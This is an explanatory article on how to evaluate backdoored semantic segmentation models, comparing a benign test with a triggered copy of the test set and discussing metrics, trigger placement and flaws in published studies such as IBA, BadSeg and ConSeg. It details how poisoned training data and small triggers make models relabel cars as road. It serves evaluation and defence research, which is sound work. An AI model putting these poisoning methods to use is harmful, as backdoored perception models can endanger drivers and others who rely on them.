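# Testing backdoored segmentation models with a triggered test set and an untouched one

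## Why a backdoored segmentation model needs two tests

Semantic segmentation gives every pixel of an image a class label such as road, car or sky. A backdoored segmentation model labels ordinary images correctly but mislabels certain pixels whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, appears. Researchers measure such a model with a benign test, which uses the untouched test set, and a poisoned test, which uses a copy of that set with the trigger in every image.

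### Segmentation and its usual score

For each pixel in an image, a segmentation model computes a probability for every class and outputs the most probable class as the pixel's label. *Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists autonomous driving, medical imaging and remote sensing among the uses of segmentation. Much of the backdoor research uses Cityscapes, a set of urban street photographs with 19 classes. In *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation*, Lan, Gu and colleagues (2023) scaled the Cityscapes training images to 512 by 1,024 pixels, so each image has more than half a million labels.

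The share of correctly labelled pixels is an obvious score, but large classes dominate it, and a model could miss every pedestrian in a street and lose very little. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), which measures the overlap between the region the model predicts for a class and the region that truly belongs to it:

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

For each class, TP (true positives) is the number of its pixels that the model labels correctly, FP (false positives) is the number of pixels from other classes that the model assigns to it, and FN (false negatives) is the number of its pixels that the model misses. Mean IoU (mIoU) averages IoU over all classes, so each class counts equally regardless of how many pixels it has.

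In a toy image of 100 pixels, 20 are car and 80 are road. The model labels 18 pixels as car, 15 of them correctly. For car, TP is 15, FP is 3 and FN is 5, so the IoU is 15/23, or 0.65. For road, TP is 77, FP is 5 (the missed car pixels) and FN is 3, so the IoU is 77/85, or 0.91. The mIoU is 0.78. If the model instead labels all 100 pixels as road, pixel accuracy only falls from 92% to 80%, but the car IoU falls to 0 and the road IoU to 0.80, which lowers the mIoU to 0.40.

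### What the backdoor does

In the central example of Lan and colleagues' Influencer Backdoor Attack (IBA), a small picture of Hello Kitty on a wall or road surface in a street scene makes the model label the cars as road. Everything else keeps its proper label. Car is the victim class, the class that the attack makes the model mislabel, and the pixels that truly belong to cars are the victim pixels. Road is the target class, the one the attacker wants those pixels to receive. The trigger, here the Hello Kitty picture, takes up 55 by 55 pixels, under 0.6% of the image, and the attack's rules don't allow it to overlap the victim pixels.

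A picture on a wall can change how a segmentation model labels a car across the street, because the model uses a pixel's surroundings to label it. An attacker who supplies some of the training images adds the trigger to a share of them and relabels their cars as road, and the model learns this association along with its ordinary task. The trigger does not have to be an artificial pattern, and Abbasi, Gong and colleagues (2025) used a motorcycle in *ConSeg*.

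Brosch and Maag (2026), in *RePAIR*, a paper on repairing such models, describe the effect on a single pixel as a transfer of probability from the victim class to the target class. Write p for the class probabilities that the pixel would get without the trigger and q for those it gets with it. In the idealised case

q = p + ξ(e_road − e_car)

where ξ is the amount of probability moved and each e is a vector with a 1 for the named class and 0 elsewhere. Road overtakes car once ξ exceeds half the gap between the two. A pixel at 0.8 car and 0.1 road flips after a shift of more than 0.35, while a pixel at 0.5 and 0.4 needs barely more than 0.05 (road must also beat every other class). Brosch and Maag offer this as a description of the dominant effect, and they do not claim that a real network is so simple. Still, it helps explain why a trigger may flip some car pixels in a scene and leave others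 alone. Success comes in degrees, and the attack success rate (ASR) expresses it as the share of victim pixels that the model labels as the target class in the poisoned test.

### Why one test is not enough

An evaluator with only the untouched images would miss the backdoor. Lan and colleagues trained DeepLabV3, a common segmentation network, once on clean Cityscapes data and once with 20% of the training images altered. On untouched images, the two models differed by 0.37 points of mIoU, and few users would reject a model over that difference. When the trigger was in view, the backdoored model labelled 93% of car pixels as road.

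Testing only on triggered images can make an attack look successful when the model has no backdoor. If a model labels every pixel of every image as road, the trigger doesn't change its output, yet its ASR is 100%. The benign test shows that the model is useless, because 18 of the 19 Cityscapes classes get an IoU of zero and the mIoU cannot exceed 1/19.

| Model | Benign test: mIoU | Poisoned test: car pixels labelled road |
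|---|---|---|
| Clean DeepLabV3 (Lan and colleagues) | 73.56% | 0.13% |
| Backdoored DeepLabV3 (Lan and colleagues) | 73.19% | 93.04% |
| Imaginary model that outputs road everywhere | at most 5.3% | 100% |

Read down either column alone and two of the three models look alike.

Damaged models like this do occur in practice, usually when a defence has gone wrong. Brosch and Maag tested a defence called Anti-Backdoor Learning, which tries to find suspicious training samples and undo their influence, on DeepLabV3+ models under eight different attacks. Against one variant of IBA, the ASR hardly changed, from 97.41% without the defence to 94.55% with it. But the mIoU on untouched images showed that the defence had damaged the models. None of the eight models trained with the defence scored above about 46%, while the undefended ones all scored above 63% and a clean model scored 78.74%. Some of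 that 94.55% presumably comes from the surviving backdoor, and some may come from the damage. The ASR cannot separate the two, so an evaluator would also have to count how many car pixels the same model labels as road when no trigger is present.

A backdoored model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger and wrongly on inputs with it. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), the paper that introduced the attack for image classifiers, includes both conditions in its definition. The user is assumed to accept a model only if its accuracy on held-out validation data reaches some threshold a*, so the backdoored model must reach a* too. For every input that contains the trigger, it must also output a different label from the one an honestly trained model would output.

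That definition includes a comparison with a clean model because a trigger can cause errors just by covering part of the image. In one experiment, Gu and colleagues placed a yellow square on traffic signs. A clean detector's average accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0% on the signs with the square, and the backdoored detector's fell from 86.4% to 1.3%. The square therefore lowered accuracy by eight points even without a backdoor. To account for this effect, careful studies also run a clean model through both tests as a control, which makes four measurements in all.

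The two tests also have to use the same scenes. If the triggered images showed smaller cars or worse light than the untouched ones, the model might miss more cars for reasons unrelated to the trigger. Adding the trigger to copies of the same images makes the trigger the only difference. Lan and colleagues followed this principle outdoors by filming street scenes under the same conditions with and without a printed Hello Kitty sheet. From 265 video frames, they measured an ASR of about 60% for the basic form of their attack.

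### How the design reached segmentation

Testing a backdoored model on both clean and triggered images predates the work on segmentation. In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues started with handwritten digits, using a few bright pixels in the corner of the image as the trigger. They reported the error on clean and triggered images separately, and scored the triggered images against the attacker's labels, so a low error there means the attack succeeded. When the trigger was meant to make each digit read as the next one up, the backdoored network had an average error of 0.56% on triggered digits and 0.48% on clean ones, compared with 0.50% on clean digits for a network without the backdoor. They concluded that validation on clean images could not reveal the attack.

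Later work on classifiers settled on clean accuracy and attack success rate. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, list these among the most common measures across computer vision. For segmentation, they replace clean accuracy with mean IoU and generalise attack success rate to the fraction of triggered inputs on which the misbehaviour the attacker wants occurs. Taken literally, this definition counts images, so someone would have to pick a cut-off to decide whether an attack succeeded when, for example, 60% of the car pixels in a photograph are labelled as road. Counting pixels avoids the need for a cut-off.

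The attacker also wants different things from different pixels. In a classification test, a triggered photograph has one label, which either changes as intended or doesn't. A triggered street scene contains car pixels that should change and building, sky and pedestrian pixels that should not. *Hidden Backdoor Attack against Semantic Segmentation Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021), the first study of backdoors in segmentation, made this distinction part of the attacker's goals. Pixels of the source class (its term for the victim class) must turn into the target class, and accuracy on the remaining pixels of the same image must not fall much. The paper reported scores for benign and attacked images separately.

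One attack by Li and colleagues shows why the pixels that should change need a separate score from the rest. Its trigger, a black line 8 pixels wide, makes the backdoored model label people as palm trees. When the researchers computed mIoU over all the pixels of the attacked images, a clean DeepLabv3 scored 26.0% and the backdoored one 26.2%. This mIoU doesn't reveal the backdoor because one class has little effect on an average over many. When the researchers counted only the pixels that should change, the clean model scored 0% and the backdoored one 77.9%.

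Li and colleagues also applied the BadNets method directly, training models to output the label map of one fixed road scene for any triggered image. Their DeepLabv3 matched that map on 96.9% of pixels and lost only half a point of mIoU on benign images. The model scores well on both triggered and untouched images, yet its backdoor replaces the entire scene, which is a much cruder and more noticeable fault than vanishing cars. A score on the pixels that should stay the same distinguishes the two kinds of backdoor.

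Lan and colleagues named the two runs "Poisoned Test" and "Benign Test". The poisoned test gives the ASR on victim pixels and the poisoned benign accuracy (PBA), which is the mIoU on all other pixels. The benign test gives the clean benign accuracy (CBA), which is the ordinary mIoU. For the DeepLabV3 model with the 93% ASR, PBA was 71.19%, against 71.43% for the clean model, so the trigger made the cars disappear and left the rest of the map about as accurate as before.

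Papers still use different names for these metrics. Zhang and colleagues report ASR, PBA and CBA, while Brosch and Maag (October 2026) report ASR with a benign and an attacked mIoU, which is closer to Li and colleagues' terms. Both papers measure each model with and without the trigger.

### Two uses of the word "poisoned"

The literature uses "poisoned" for both training data and test data, but the term means something different in each case. In a poisoned training set, the attacker has added the trigger and false labels to a minority of the images. The poisoning rate is the share of images altered, so at 5% an attacker alters roughly 149 of the 2,975 Cityscapes training images. The poisoned test set is a copy of the test set in which the evaluator has added the trigger to every image, so even a "5% poisoned" model is tested on images that are 100% triggered. No model trains on this copy,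 and the evaluator keeps the true label maps to identify which pixels are cars.

To build the triggered test set, the evaluator has to know the trigger, and a person who downloads a model normally does not. Gu and colleagues treat the trigger as the attacker's secret. Their user has only a validation set of clean images, so the user can run only the benign test, which a good backdoor passes. The two tests together measure a backdoor that somebody already knows about, and they are not a method for finding unknown ones. A model that does not react to a Hello Kitty trigger may still have learned to react to something else.

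## Building the triggered copy of the test set

Most of the work in building the triggered copy involves the label maps, since pasting a small picture into a photograph is easy. The label maps show where the trigger may go and which pixels belong to the victim class, and they are needed to compute the attack success rate (ASR).

### Choosing images that have labels

The official test split is often unusable because benchmark organisers tend to withhold its labels. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 500 validation and 1,525 test images for Cityscapes. *Inference with pretrained models*, a guide to the common segmentation toolkit MMSegmentation, describes how to save a network's predictions for the test images as image files and send them to an official evaluation server. PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of everyday photographs also used in much of this research, has a server for its test images too.

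A server like this cannot replace the label maps. It scores ordinary predictions with IoU, and a car IoU near zero would show that the cars had disappeared from the predictions but not whether their pixels had been labeled as road. The evaluator also needs the maps much earlier, when placing the trigger, to keep it off the cars.

Researchers usually test on the validation split, whose labels are public, and Lan and colleagues probably did too. They describe a poisoned test on "all images in the test set" and give the sizes of all three Cityscapes splits, but they don't state which one produced the scores. In *IBA*, the code they published with the paper, they credit an older codebase called semseg as their inspiration. According to the copy of semseg's instructions on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, semseg tests on 500 validation images for Cityscapes and 1,449 for VOC. If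 Lan and colleagues kept those defaults, their Cityscapes ASR comes from 500 street scenes. This is an inference from a related codebase, but using the test split would require label maps that outsiders don't have.

Using the validation split has a small drawback. Lan and colleagues compared several trigger sizes and other attack settings before choosing the ones for their main experiments. If they made those choices using the same 500 images they later tested on, the published figures make the attack look slightly more effective than it is. An evaluator who wants to tune anything can set aside part of the validation split for it.

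In *ConSeg*, Abbasi and colleagues write that all 1,525 Cityscapes test images have label maps. The public download does include a file for each image, but these files are placeholders that mark the picture as a region to ignore. Counting victim pixels before running any model reveals the problem, because the total is zero. For VOC, Abbasi and colleagues pooled 2,914 labelled images and made their own 70/20/10 split, which leaves about 291 for testing. Such a split is sound as long as it is made before any poisoning, so that no test scene also appears in the training data. But the scores cannot be compared with those on the standard 1,449 images, and other people need the list of file names to reproduce them.

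### Resizing first, pasting second

Cityscapes photographs are 1,024 pixels high and 2,048 wide. Lan and colleagues halve both dimensions, and their 55-pixel trigger covers about 0.6% of the smaller image. If an evaluator pasted the trigger into the full-size photograph and then halved both dimensions, the trigger would be about 27 pixels wide and cover only 0.14% of the image.

That difference could determine the result. When Lan and colleagues trained models with triggers of different sizes, at a 10% poisoning rate, the ASR was 73.21% for a 55-pixel trigger, 14.02% for a 30-pixel one and under 1% for a 25-pixel one. These models were trained on the smaller triggers, so the figures don't measure the effect of shrinking only the test trigger. But an evaluator who shrinks it by accident could easily mistake a working backdoor for a weak one. Halving the image also blends neighbouring pixels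 and softens the trigger's edges. It is therefore safer to resize the image before pasting the trigger, and not to resize it again afterwards.

The label map has to shrink with the image, but it needs a different resizing method. Image resizing normally averages neighbouring pixels, and averaging class numbers can produce the number of an unrelated class. In Cityscapes, road is class 0 and car is class 13, so an averaged pixel on the boundary between them would get 6 or 7, the numbers for traffic lights and traffic signs. Nearest-neighbour resizing avoids this by copying one of the original labels.

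Trigger sizes in pixels are hard to compare across papers because image sizes differ. Abbasi and colleagues resize every image to 256 by 256 pixels and try triggers from 5 by 5 up to 20 by 20. Their largest trigger covers 0.6% of the image, the same share as the Hello Kitty picture, which is much larger in pixels. Resizing a Cityscapes photograph to a square also distorts it, so a square trigger pasted before resizing would come out twice as tall as it is wide. Reports should give the trigger's share of the image along with its pixel size.

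### Finding a permitted position and pasting

Lan and colleagues require the trigger to stay off the victim pixels and to lie within a single class, so that it doesn't straddle a wall and a pavement, for example. An evaluator can apply both rules by sliding a 55-by-55 window over the label map and keeping each position where all 3,025 pixels belong to one class other than car. The evaluator then chooses one of these positions and uses it for every model.

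Checking only the trigger's centre can leave part of the trigger on the victim. The algorithm Lan and colleagues published for placing triggers near the victim accepts a pixel as the trigger's centre if its distance to the nearest victim pixel lies between a lower and an upper limit. A 55-pixel trigger extends 27 pixels beyond its centre on each side, so a centre 20 pixels from a car would satisfy limits of 0 and 60 but still put part of the trigger on the car. If the evaluator also checks that the whole trigger window stays off the victim, the smallest distance possible within those limits is 28 pixels.

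The two rules seem to matter more for realism than for the attack. Lan and colleagues dropped each in turn when poisoning training images. At a 5% poisoning rate, the ASR was 62.13% with both rules, 61.98% when the trigger could straddle classes and 61.81% when it sat on victim pixels. The second rule is also worth keeping in a test copy because a trigger on a car hides some of the pixels that the ASR should count.

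The rule should also cover pixels that have no class. Cityscapes leaves parts of each scene unlabelled, including the bonnet of the car that carried the camera. A printed sheet in the street could never appear over the bonnet, though a trigger may be easy to place there. Abbasi and colleagues put their training triggers in these unlabelled areas and moved them elsewhere at test time. The ASR then ranged from 89.24% on road to 95.66% on buildings, so an evaluator should record the surface under each trigger.

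Li and colleagues give a formula that covers most ways of adding a trigger:

x′ = (1 − λ) ⊗ x + λ ⊗ t

Here x is the original image, t is an image of the same size that contains the trigger, and ⊗ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The value λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the trigger covers each pixel. For an opaque patch, λ is 1 inside the square and 0 everywhere else. For Li and colleagues' black line, λ is 1 in the top eight rows and t is black, so the trigger's position is fixed. When Lan and colleagues recreated this line on Cityscapes, it covered 8,192 pixels, almost three times as many as their own trigger did.

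Zhang and colleagues use partly transparent shapes as triggers, often with an intensity λ of 0.4. At that intensity, a black trigger lowers a pixel's brightness from 200 to 120, and the surface underneath stays visible.

The finished images should be in a lossless format such as PNG. JPEG compression changes pixels throughout the image, so the trigger would no longer be the only difference between the two test sets. An easy way to check is to subtract each original from its triggered version. With an opaque trigger 55 pixels on a side, the result should be zero outside that 3,025-pixel square.

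### The labels under and around the trigger

The trigger covers part of a wall or a road, but the label map keeps the original class for that part. Lan and colleagues compare all non-victim pixels with the ground truth, so by their definition the correct label for the Hello Kitty picture is the class of whatever it covers. A model that labels the picture as a traffic sign makes an error.

Errors on the trigger can noticeably lower mIoU even though it covers only 0.6% of the image, because mIoU counts small classes as heavily as large ones. Suppose real traffic signs fill 1% of each image, or 5,243 pixels, and an otherwise perfect model labels every trigger as traffic sign. The 3,025 false pixels lower the IoU for signs from 1 to 0.63. With 19 classes, this alone takes almost two points off the mIoU, more than the 0.37 points that separated Lan and colleagues' clean and backdoored models in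 the benign test. A real model will rarely mislabel the trigger so consistently. Still, the evaluator should either run a clean model on the triggered copy to measure the effect, or exclude the covered pixels from every model's score and report the exclusion.

When the trigger is a pasted object, the triggered copy needs its own true label map, which differs from the original where the object was pasted. Abbasi and colleagues cut a motorcycle out of one photograph and paste it into others along with its label. This is correct, since the new pixels do show a motorcycle.

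The evaluator derives the attacker's labels from the true map. These labels form the map that a perfectly successful attack would produce. Li and colleagues represent the change as a table A with one row and one column per class. A 1 in row i and column j means that pixels of class i become class j, and each row contains exactly one 1. For the Hello Kitty attack, the car row has its 1 in the road column, and every other class maps to itself. An attack on both cars and pedestrians changes two rows. An attack that turns the whole scene into wall has all its 1s in the wall column.

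The triggered test set must keep both the true label map and the attacker's label map for each image. In the attacker's map, a pixel marked road may be real road or a relabelled car, and the map doesn't show which. Computing the attack success rate (ASR) therefore requires the true map to find the cars, while the attacker's map is useful for scores such as Li and colleagues' attacked mIoU.

The published IBA code saves altered images and labels in folders whose names begin with "poisonedImage_" and "poisonedLabel_". An evaluator who reuses these files should check the labels against the originals, because Lan and colleagues list a setting called test_PRL that is on by default. PRL stands for Pixel Random Labeling, a variant of the attack in which they assign random classes to 50,000 non-victim pixels in each altered training image, nearly a tenth of a Cityscapes image at their resolution.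 They don't explain what the setting changes at test time. If it scrambled the labels used for scoring, measured accuracy on non-victim pixels would fall even where the model was right.

### Saving the copy and running it unchanged

The evaluator should build the triggered copy once and save it. If the test program places triggers afresh at each run, two models may face different images, and nobody can later tell which ones. Beside the images belongs a small file that lists, for each picture:

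- the original file name and the size after resizing
- the coordinates of the trigger's centre and the class underneath it
- the number of victim pixels
- whether the image had a permitted position.

With this file, someone else can rebuild the copy exactly without downloading it.

The test program can still alter a carefully built copy. Training programs often flip or crop images at random, and anyone who reuses the training code for testing has to switch this off. Some test programs also average a model's predictions over an image and its mirror image, or over several image sizes. This mirrors or resizes the trigger too, and the model may respond to the changed trigger differently. Averaging can also change ordinary accuracy. In semseg's published results for VOC, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, testing at several sizes raised PSPNet50's mIoU from 77.05% to 78.02%. A clean model tested one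 way and a backdoored model tested the other could therefore differ by about a point just because of the test method.

Cropping can remove the trigger from the network's input. MMSegmentation offers a "whole" mode, which feeds the entire image to the network, and a "sliding" mode, which moves a smaller window across it. Semseg uses windows of 713 by 713 pixels for Cityscapes. On an image 1,024 pixels wide, two such windows cover the full width, and each leaves out 311 columns at the far side. If a car is in the leftmost 311 columns and the trigger is in the rightmost 311, no window contains both. The network labels the car without the trigger in its input, so the attack fails and the backdoor looks weak. Testing on whole images avoids this. If there isn't enough memory for that, all the models should at least use the same windows in both tests.

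### Images that have no victim or no room

Nearly every scene in a Cityscapes test contains a car, but most VOC photographs contain no person, the victim class that Lan and colleagues chose for that dataset. Images without a person contribute nothing to the ASR if the evaluator pools victim pixels over the whole set. They are still worth keeping because they show whether the trigger disturbs scenes that the attack should leave alone. A rule that places the trigger close to the nearest victim pixel cannot be applied to them, so the evaluator needs a fallback, such as any permitted position.

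Images without a permitted position are a bigger problem. A crowded scene may have no clear area large enough for the trigger, especially if the trigger is large. Lan and colleagues had this problem when they varied the trigger size on their training images. With a trigger of 80 by 80 pixels, the ASR was 39.21% when they left such images unaltered and 85.31% when they put the trigger in a random position instead. At 95 by 95 pixels, the ASR was 0.76% and 92.46%, respectively.

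They suggest that a lack of room caused the collapse. This is a little surprising, because most street scenes contain a 95-pixel square of plain road. Some further restriction, perhaps a maximum distance from the nearest car, may also have ruled out positions. At the 55-pixel size they settled on, both policies gave 73.21%, which suggests that few images lacked room.

In those experiments, the policy changed what the model learned. In a poisoned test, it changes the score of a finished model. Suppose the evaluator leaves some images without a trigger but still counts their victim pixels. Write u for the share of all victim pixels in those images, a for the true ASR where the trigger is present, and b for the rate at which the model labels victim pixels as the target class when it is absent. Then

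measured ASR = (1 − u)a + ub

With u at 10%, a at 95% and b close to zero, the measured ASR is 85.5%. The backdoor works as well as before, and the 9.5-point drop from a comes from the test set.

The share u is a share of victim pixels, and a few images can contain many of them. Scenes packed with large cars have the least space for a trigger. If 20 of 500 images lack room and each has 2.5 times the average car area, these 4% of the images contain 10% of the victim pixels. Counting images instead of pixels would understate the problem by more than half.

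If every model is tested on the same files, this dilution rarely changes their ranking. An ASR of 95% falls to 85.5% and one of 60% falls to 54%, so the better attack still leads, by 31.5 points instead of 35. Comparisons between papers are affected more, because one group may leave images without room for the trigger untriggered and another may drop them. Lan and colleagues report that all their test images contained a trigger, but they explain how they handle images without room only for the poisoned training data.

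The cleanest remedy is to drop these images from both tests, so that the two still cover the same scenes, and to report how many were dropped and what share of the victim pixels they held. This leaves a higher proportion of open streets in the tests. An evaluator who wants to keep the crowded scenes can relax the placement rule for those images, for instance by letting the trigger straddle two classes, and report their score separately.

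Stricter placement rules leave fewer images. When Abbasi and colleagues moved their motorcycle trigger to various distances from its position in training, they got an ASR of 97.36% at 230 pixels and 94.05% at 255 pixels. Only two test images qualified at 230 pixels, and they acknowledge that the small number may have inflated the result, so the three-point gap means very little. The scenes also change with the distance because different images qualify, so a report should give the image count beside each ASR.

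### When the trigger is an ordinary object

Some attacks use a trigger that already appears in photographs, which Li and colleagues call a semantic trigger. One version of their palm-tree attack uses a wall in the picture instead of the black line. Nothing is added to the image, so the formula for adding the trigger reduces to x′ = x. To poison the training data, they selected all images that contained both a wall and a person. An evaluator has to select test images in the same way, so the "triggered copy" becomes a collection of different scenes.

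Using walls as the trigger undermines the basic comparison, because photographs with walls show rooms and courtyards, while photographs without them show more fields and beaches, and a model may recognise people better in one group than in the other. For example, Li and colleagues ran their fixed-road-scene attack once with the black line as the trigger and once with grass, and scored clean models on both sets of triggered images. A clean DeepLabv3 matched the road scene on 8.9% of pixels in images with the black line and on 13.0% in images with grass. The other two clean networks showed the same gap of a little over four points. None of the three had a backdoor, so the choice of images probably accounts for most of the difference, presumably because outdoor scenes with grass resemble a road scene more than an average picture does.

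A clean model can correct for this if it runs on both groups of images. For the palm attack, let B be the share of person pixels that the backdoored model labels as palm and C the same share for the clean model. The evaluator measures both on images with a wall and on images without one:

effect of the trigger = (B_wall − B_no wall) − (C_wall − C_no wall)

This correction removes any difference between the two groups that affects both models equally. Li and colleagues test the palm attack with both the line and the wall but give only one row of clean-model scores for it, so readers cannot make the correction themselves. The correction hardly matters for that attack's ASR, because the clean model labelled 0% of the person pixels as palm. It could matter a great deal for classes that clean models often confuse, such as bus and truck.

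Object triggers also affect the benign test, because an ordinary test set contains walls and so some of its images already carry the trigger. Another of Li and colleagues' attacks makes the model label everything as wall. With the black line as the trigger, the backdoored DeepLabv3 labelled 74.1% of pixels correctly on benign images, slightly more than the clean model's 73.3%, but with a wall as the trigger it labelled only 66.2% correctly. The backdoor may have damaged the model's general accuracy, or walls in the benign images may have activated it. To find out, the evaluator can split the benign set by whether a wall is present and score the two parts separately.

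Pasting an object avoids the selection problem, and *ConSeg* shows that this works for a motorcycle. The original and triggered images differ only where the cut-out is pasted. At test time, Abbasi and colleagues also replaced the cut-out used in training with other motorcycles. The ASR stayed between 94.12% and 94.54%, even when the replacement came from BDD100K, a different collection of street photographs. So an evaluator can use several cut-outs and does not need the attacker's exact picture.

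If almost any motorcycle activates the backdoor, the real motorcycles in Cityscapes may activate it too. Images that already contain a motorcycle should therefore be grouped separately in both tests, because they contain a trigger even in the benign test and the poisoned test adds a second one.

### Triggers that should sometimes do nothing

Adding the trigger to every image works when the attacker wants every victim pixel to change. BadSeg, the attack framework of Zhang and colleagues, includes two narrower kinds of backdoor. For these, the triggered copy also has to contain cases where the model should behave normally.

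In an instance-level attack, only the car that carries the trigger should turn into road, and the other cars should remain cars. A class map marks all cars alike, so the evaluator needs a map that separates individual cars and a record of which ones carry the trigger. Only those cars count towards the ASR. A second score is the share of pixels in the other cars that turn into road, which for a precise attack should be close to the share for a clean model.

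Zhang and colleagues mark one car, three cars or all the cars, and report ASRs of 90.76%, 92.45% and 94.28% for the attack that turns cars into road. They don't report a separate score for the unmarked cars. Their accuracy on non-victim pixels is some indirect evidence that the model still labels those cars correctly, but only if the calculation includes them rather than leaving out every car pixel. With one marked car it was 64.21%, against 64.56% on clean images. If all the unmarked cars had been labelled as road, the IoU for cars would have dropped to about zero, and the mean over 19 classes would have fallen by several points.

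These triggers also sit on the victim object, usually at its centre and with an eighth of its width. The patch hides a few victim pixels in every marked car. The evaluator should decide in advance whether these pixels count, because a model could label the patch as road without changing its labels for the rest of the car.

A conditional attack requires the trigger together with some other feature. In Zhang and colleagues' example, the model labels a car as road only if the car is red and carries the trigger. The untouched images already include red cars without the trigger. The triggered copy must put the trigger on blue, white and black cars too, and the model should still label these as cars.

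Without triggered cars of other colours, the test cannot distinguish a conditional backdoor from an ordinary one. A model that erases every triggered car gets the same ASR as one that erases only the red ones. Zhang and colleagues report ASRs of 89.67% to 92.04% for the attack that turns red cars into road, along with the two accuracy scores, but no rate for triggered cars of other colours. Their figures therefore show that the backdoor works on red cars, but not that it stays inactive on others. Testing this takes an evaluator a modest amount of extra work. Street datasets don't normally record the colour of cars, so someone has to sort them by hand and publish the list, including how they classified borderline colours such as dark orange.

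### Filming a printed trigger

A digital copy does not show whether the trigger would work on a real street, where a camera captures it at an angle and in changing light. In the outdoor test that produced the 265 video frames, Lan and colleagues placed their printed sheet on roads and trees. The sheet surely measured 841 by 841 mm, as the appendix states, although the main text gives its size as 840 mm², about the size of a postage stamp.

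The experiments tested the basic attack and two variants, each with 10% of the training images altered. One variant, Pixel Random Labeling, uses scrambled labels. The other, Nearest Neighbor Injection, places the trigger close to the victim pixels in the training images.

| Variant | ASR on the digital triggered copy | ASR in the filmed scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Basic attack | 72.31% | 60.23% |
| Nearest Neighbor Injection | 87.06% | 63.51% |
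| Pixel Random Labeling | 95.14% | 64.29% |

(The appendix text gives 60.13% for the basic attack outdoors.) The attack clearly still works to some extent after printing and filming, but the differences between the variants nearly disappear outdoors. Pixel Random Labeling beats the basic attack by almost 23 points on the digital copy and by four outdoors. Frames from the same video show nearly the same scene, so the 265 frames amount to far fewer independent trials, and the four-point lead may not appear again on a second day of filming.

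Lan and colleagues labelled these frames by running a clean DeepLabV3 on them and treating its output as the truth. They then changed the car labels to road to get the attacker's labels. This saves a person from outlining every object in every frame, but it changes what the scores mean. If the clean model misses a car, that car's pixels are not counted as victim pixels, so the ASR covers only the cars that are easy for a similar network to recognise.

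The accuracy scores change even more. The backdoored models reached an mIoU of about 73% on untouched Cityscapes images with human labels, but between 88% and 90% in the filmed scenes, both with and without the trigger. Lan and colleagues attribute the difference to the conditions in which they captured the images. A likelier reason is that the filmed scenes are scored against the output of a clean model. The backdoored models share its architecture and most of its training data, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and if both models label a hedge as a wall, the label counts as correct. The scores are therefore useful for spotting side effects of the trigger, but they don't measure how accurate the models are. It is also unclear which score belongs to which condition. For the basic attack, the text gives 89.72% without the trigger and 88.45% with it, while the table reverses them.

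Filming each scene twice adds another source of error. Lan and colleagues tried to keep the camera angles similar, but pedestrians moved and the light varied. Their illustration shows a clean label map made from the scene without the sheet. If they scored the frames with the sheet against such maps, every small shift of the camera produced false labels along the edges of objects. A five-pixel shift leaves a strip along one side of a car that is labelled car in the map but shows something else in the picture. The strip is 2.5% of the width of a car 200 pixels wide, and 12.5% of the width of a distant car 40 pixels wide. If the strip shows road, the model's correct label is counted as a successful attack, and if it shows a building, a failed attack is counted. Neither error can occur on a digital copy.

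Lan and colleagues could have measured this error by running a clean model on the frames with and without the sheet and comparing its outputs. The difference would show how much the labels change when no backdoor is involved, but they don't report that comparison. Filming parked cars with a camera on a tripod would reduce the error, and outlining only the cars by hand in a few dozen frames would be enough to check the ASR.

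## Keeping trigger position the same across methods

Two attack methods may score differently in the poisoned test because the methods differ or because the evaluator put the trigger in different places. To rule out the second cause, Lan and colleagues keep the trigger in the same position for every method they compare, unless they state otherwise.

Each test image must have its trigger in the same position for every method, but the position can differ between images. If the trigger is on a pavement at the left of one street scene and on a building at the right of the next, every model must receive both scenes with the trigger in those places. Work on classifiers seldom needed this distinction, because attackers usually put the trigger in one fixed spot, such as the corner of the image in Gu and colleagues' work on handwritten digits. Lan and colleagues vary the location from image to image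 because they want a trigger that someone could print and leave in a street, where nobody controls its position relative to the cars.

The rule applies only to the test images. During training, the basic attack puts the trigger in a random permitted position, while Nearest Neighbor Injection (NNI) uses the position closest to the victim pixels. Pixel Random Labeling (PRL) doesn't depend on a nearby trigger. Its scrambled labels are meant to make the network use more of the image when it labels each pixel. These differences are part of the methods, so a fair test keeps them and fixes only the test positions.

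### Three ways to hold the position fixed

An evaluator can give every method identical coordinates, an identical placement rule or identical files.

To use identical coordinates, the evaluator records one trigger centre for each image and places every method's trigger there. The distance to the cars and the surface under the trigger are then the same for all methods. The patterns can differ, so this also works for comparing a Hello Kitty picture with an apple. The triggers should be the same size, though, because a larger one with the same centre extends closer to the cars and may overlap them.

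A placement rule might put the trigger's centre within 60 pixels of the nearest car. If the evaluator applies this rule afresh for each model, the models get the same range of distances but not the same positions, and chance affects the comparison. Suppose position alone makes the ASR in a single image vary with a standard deviation of 20 points. Over 500 images with equal numbers of victim pixels, placement then gives the difference between two models a standard error of

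20 × √(2/500) ≈ 1.3 points

With shared coordinates, most of this error cancels if the same positions are easy or hard for both models. A 20-point lead is large enough to trust with or without shared coordinates, but a lead of one or two points is not. The error also disappears if the placement rule allows only one position for each image and trigger size. The NNI algorithm, for example, picks the eligible position with the smallest distance, so it should give the same coordinates every time, apart from ties.

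The strictest option is to test every model on the same saved images, so that resizing, blending and compression match as well as the trigger's position. This only works for methods that share a trigger, since a model trained with a Hello Kitty trigger shouldn't react to an apple.

Lan and colleagues seem to position the trigger by a rule. The instructions published with their code list a switch called test_NNI, on by default, which turns on nearest-neighbour placement in the test, and two settings for the permitted range of distances. They include no mention of stored coordinates or a random seed. Lan and colleagues save the altered images, but suggest using them to train other models, not as a shared test set. The instructions don't confirm that the test program always picks the nearest eligible position, but if it does, the trigger will have the same coordinates for every method.

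Lan and colleagues list separate switches for NNI in training and in testing, but only one pair of distance limits. Anyone who reuses the code and changes these limits before running both stages may therefore move the training triggers as well as the test triggers.

### Why distance might matter

A trigger on a wall can affect a car pixel only through the network's use of context, which has a spatial pattern. Abbasi and colleagues explain that DeepLabV3 gathers context with atrous convolutions, filters that sample a feature map at spaced points. An ordinary 3-by-3 filter samples nine adjacent cells. At a rate of r, the filter still samples nine cells, but they are r cells apart, so it covers a square 2r + 1 cells wide. DeepLabV3 runs several rates in parallel and joins the results to combine fine detail with wider context.

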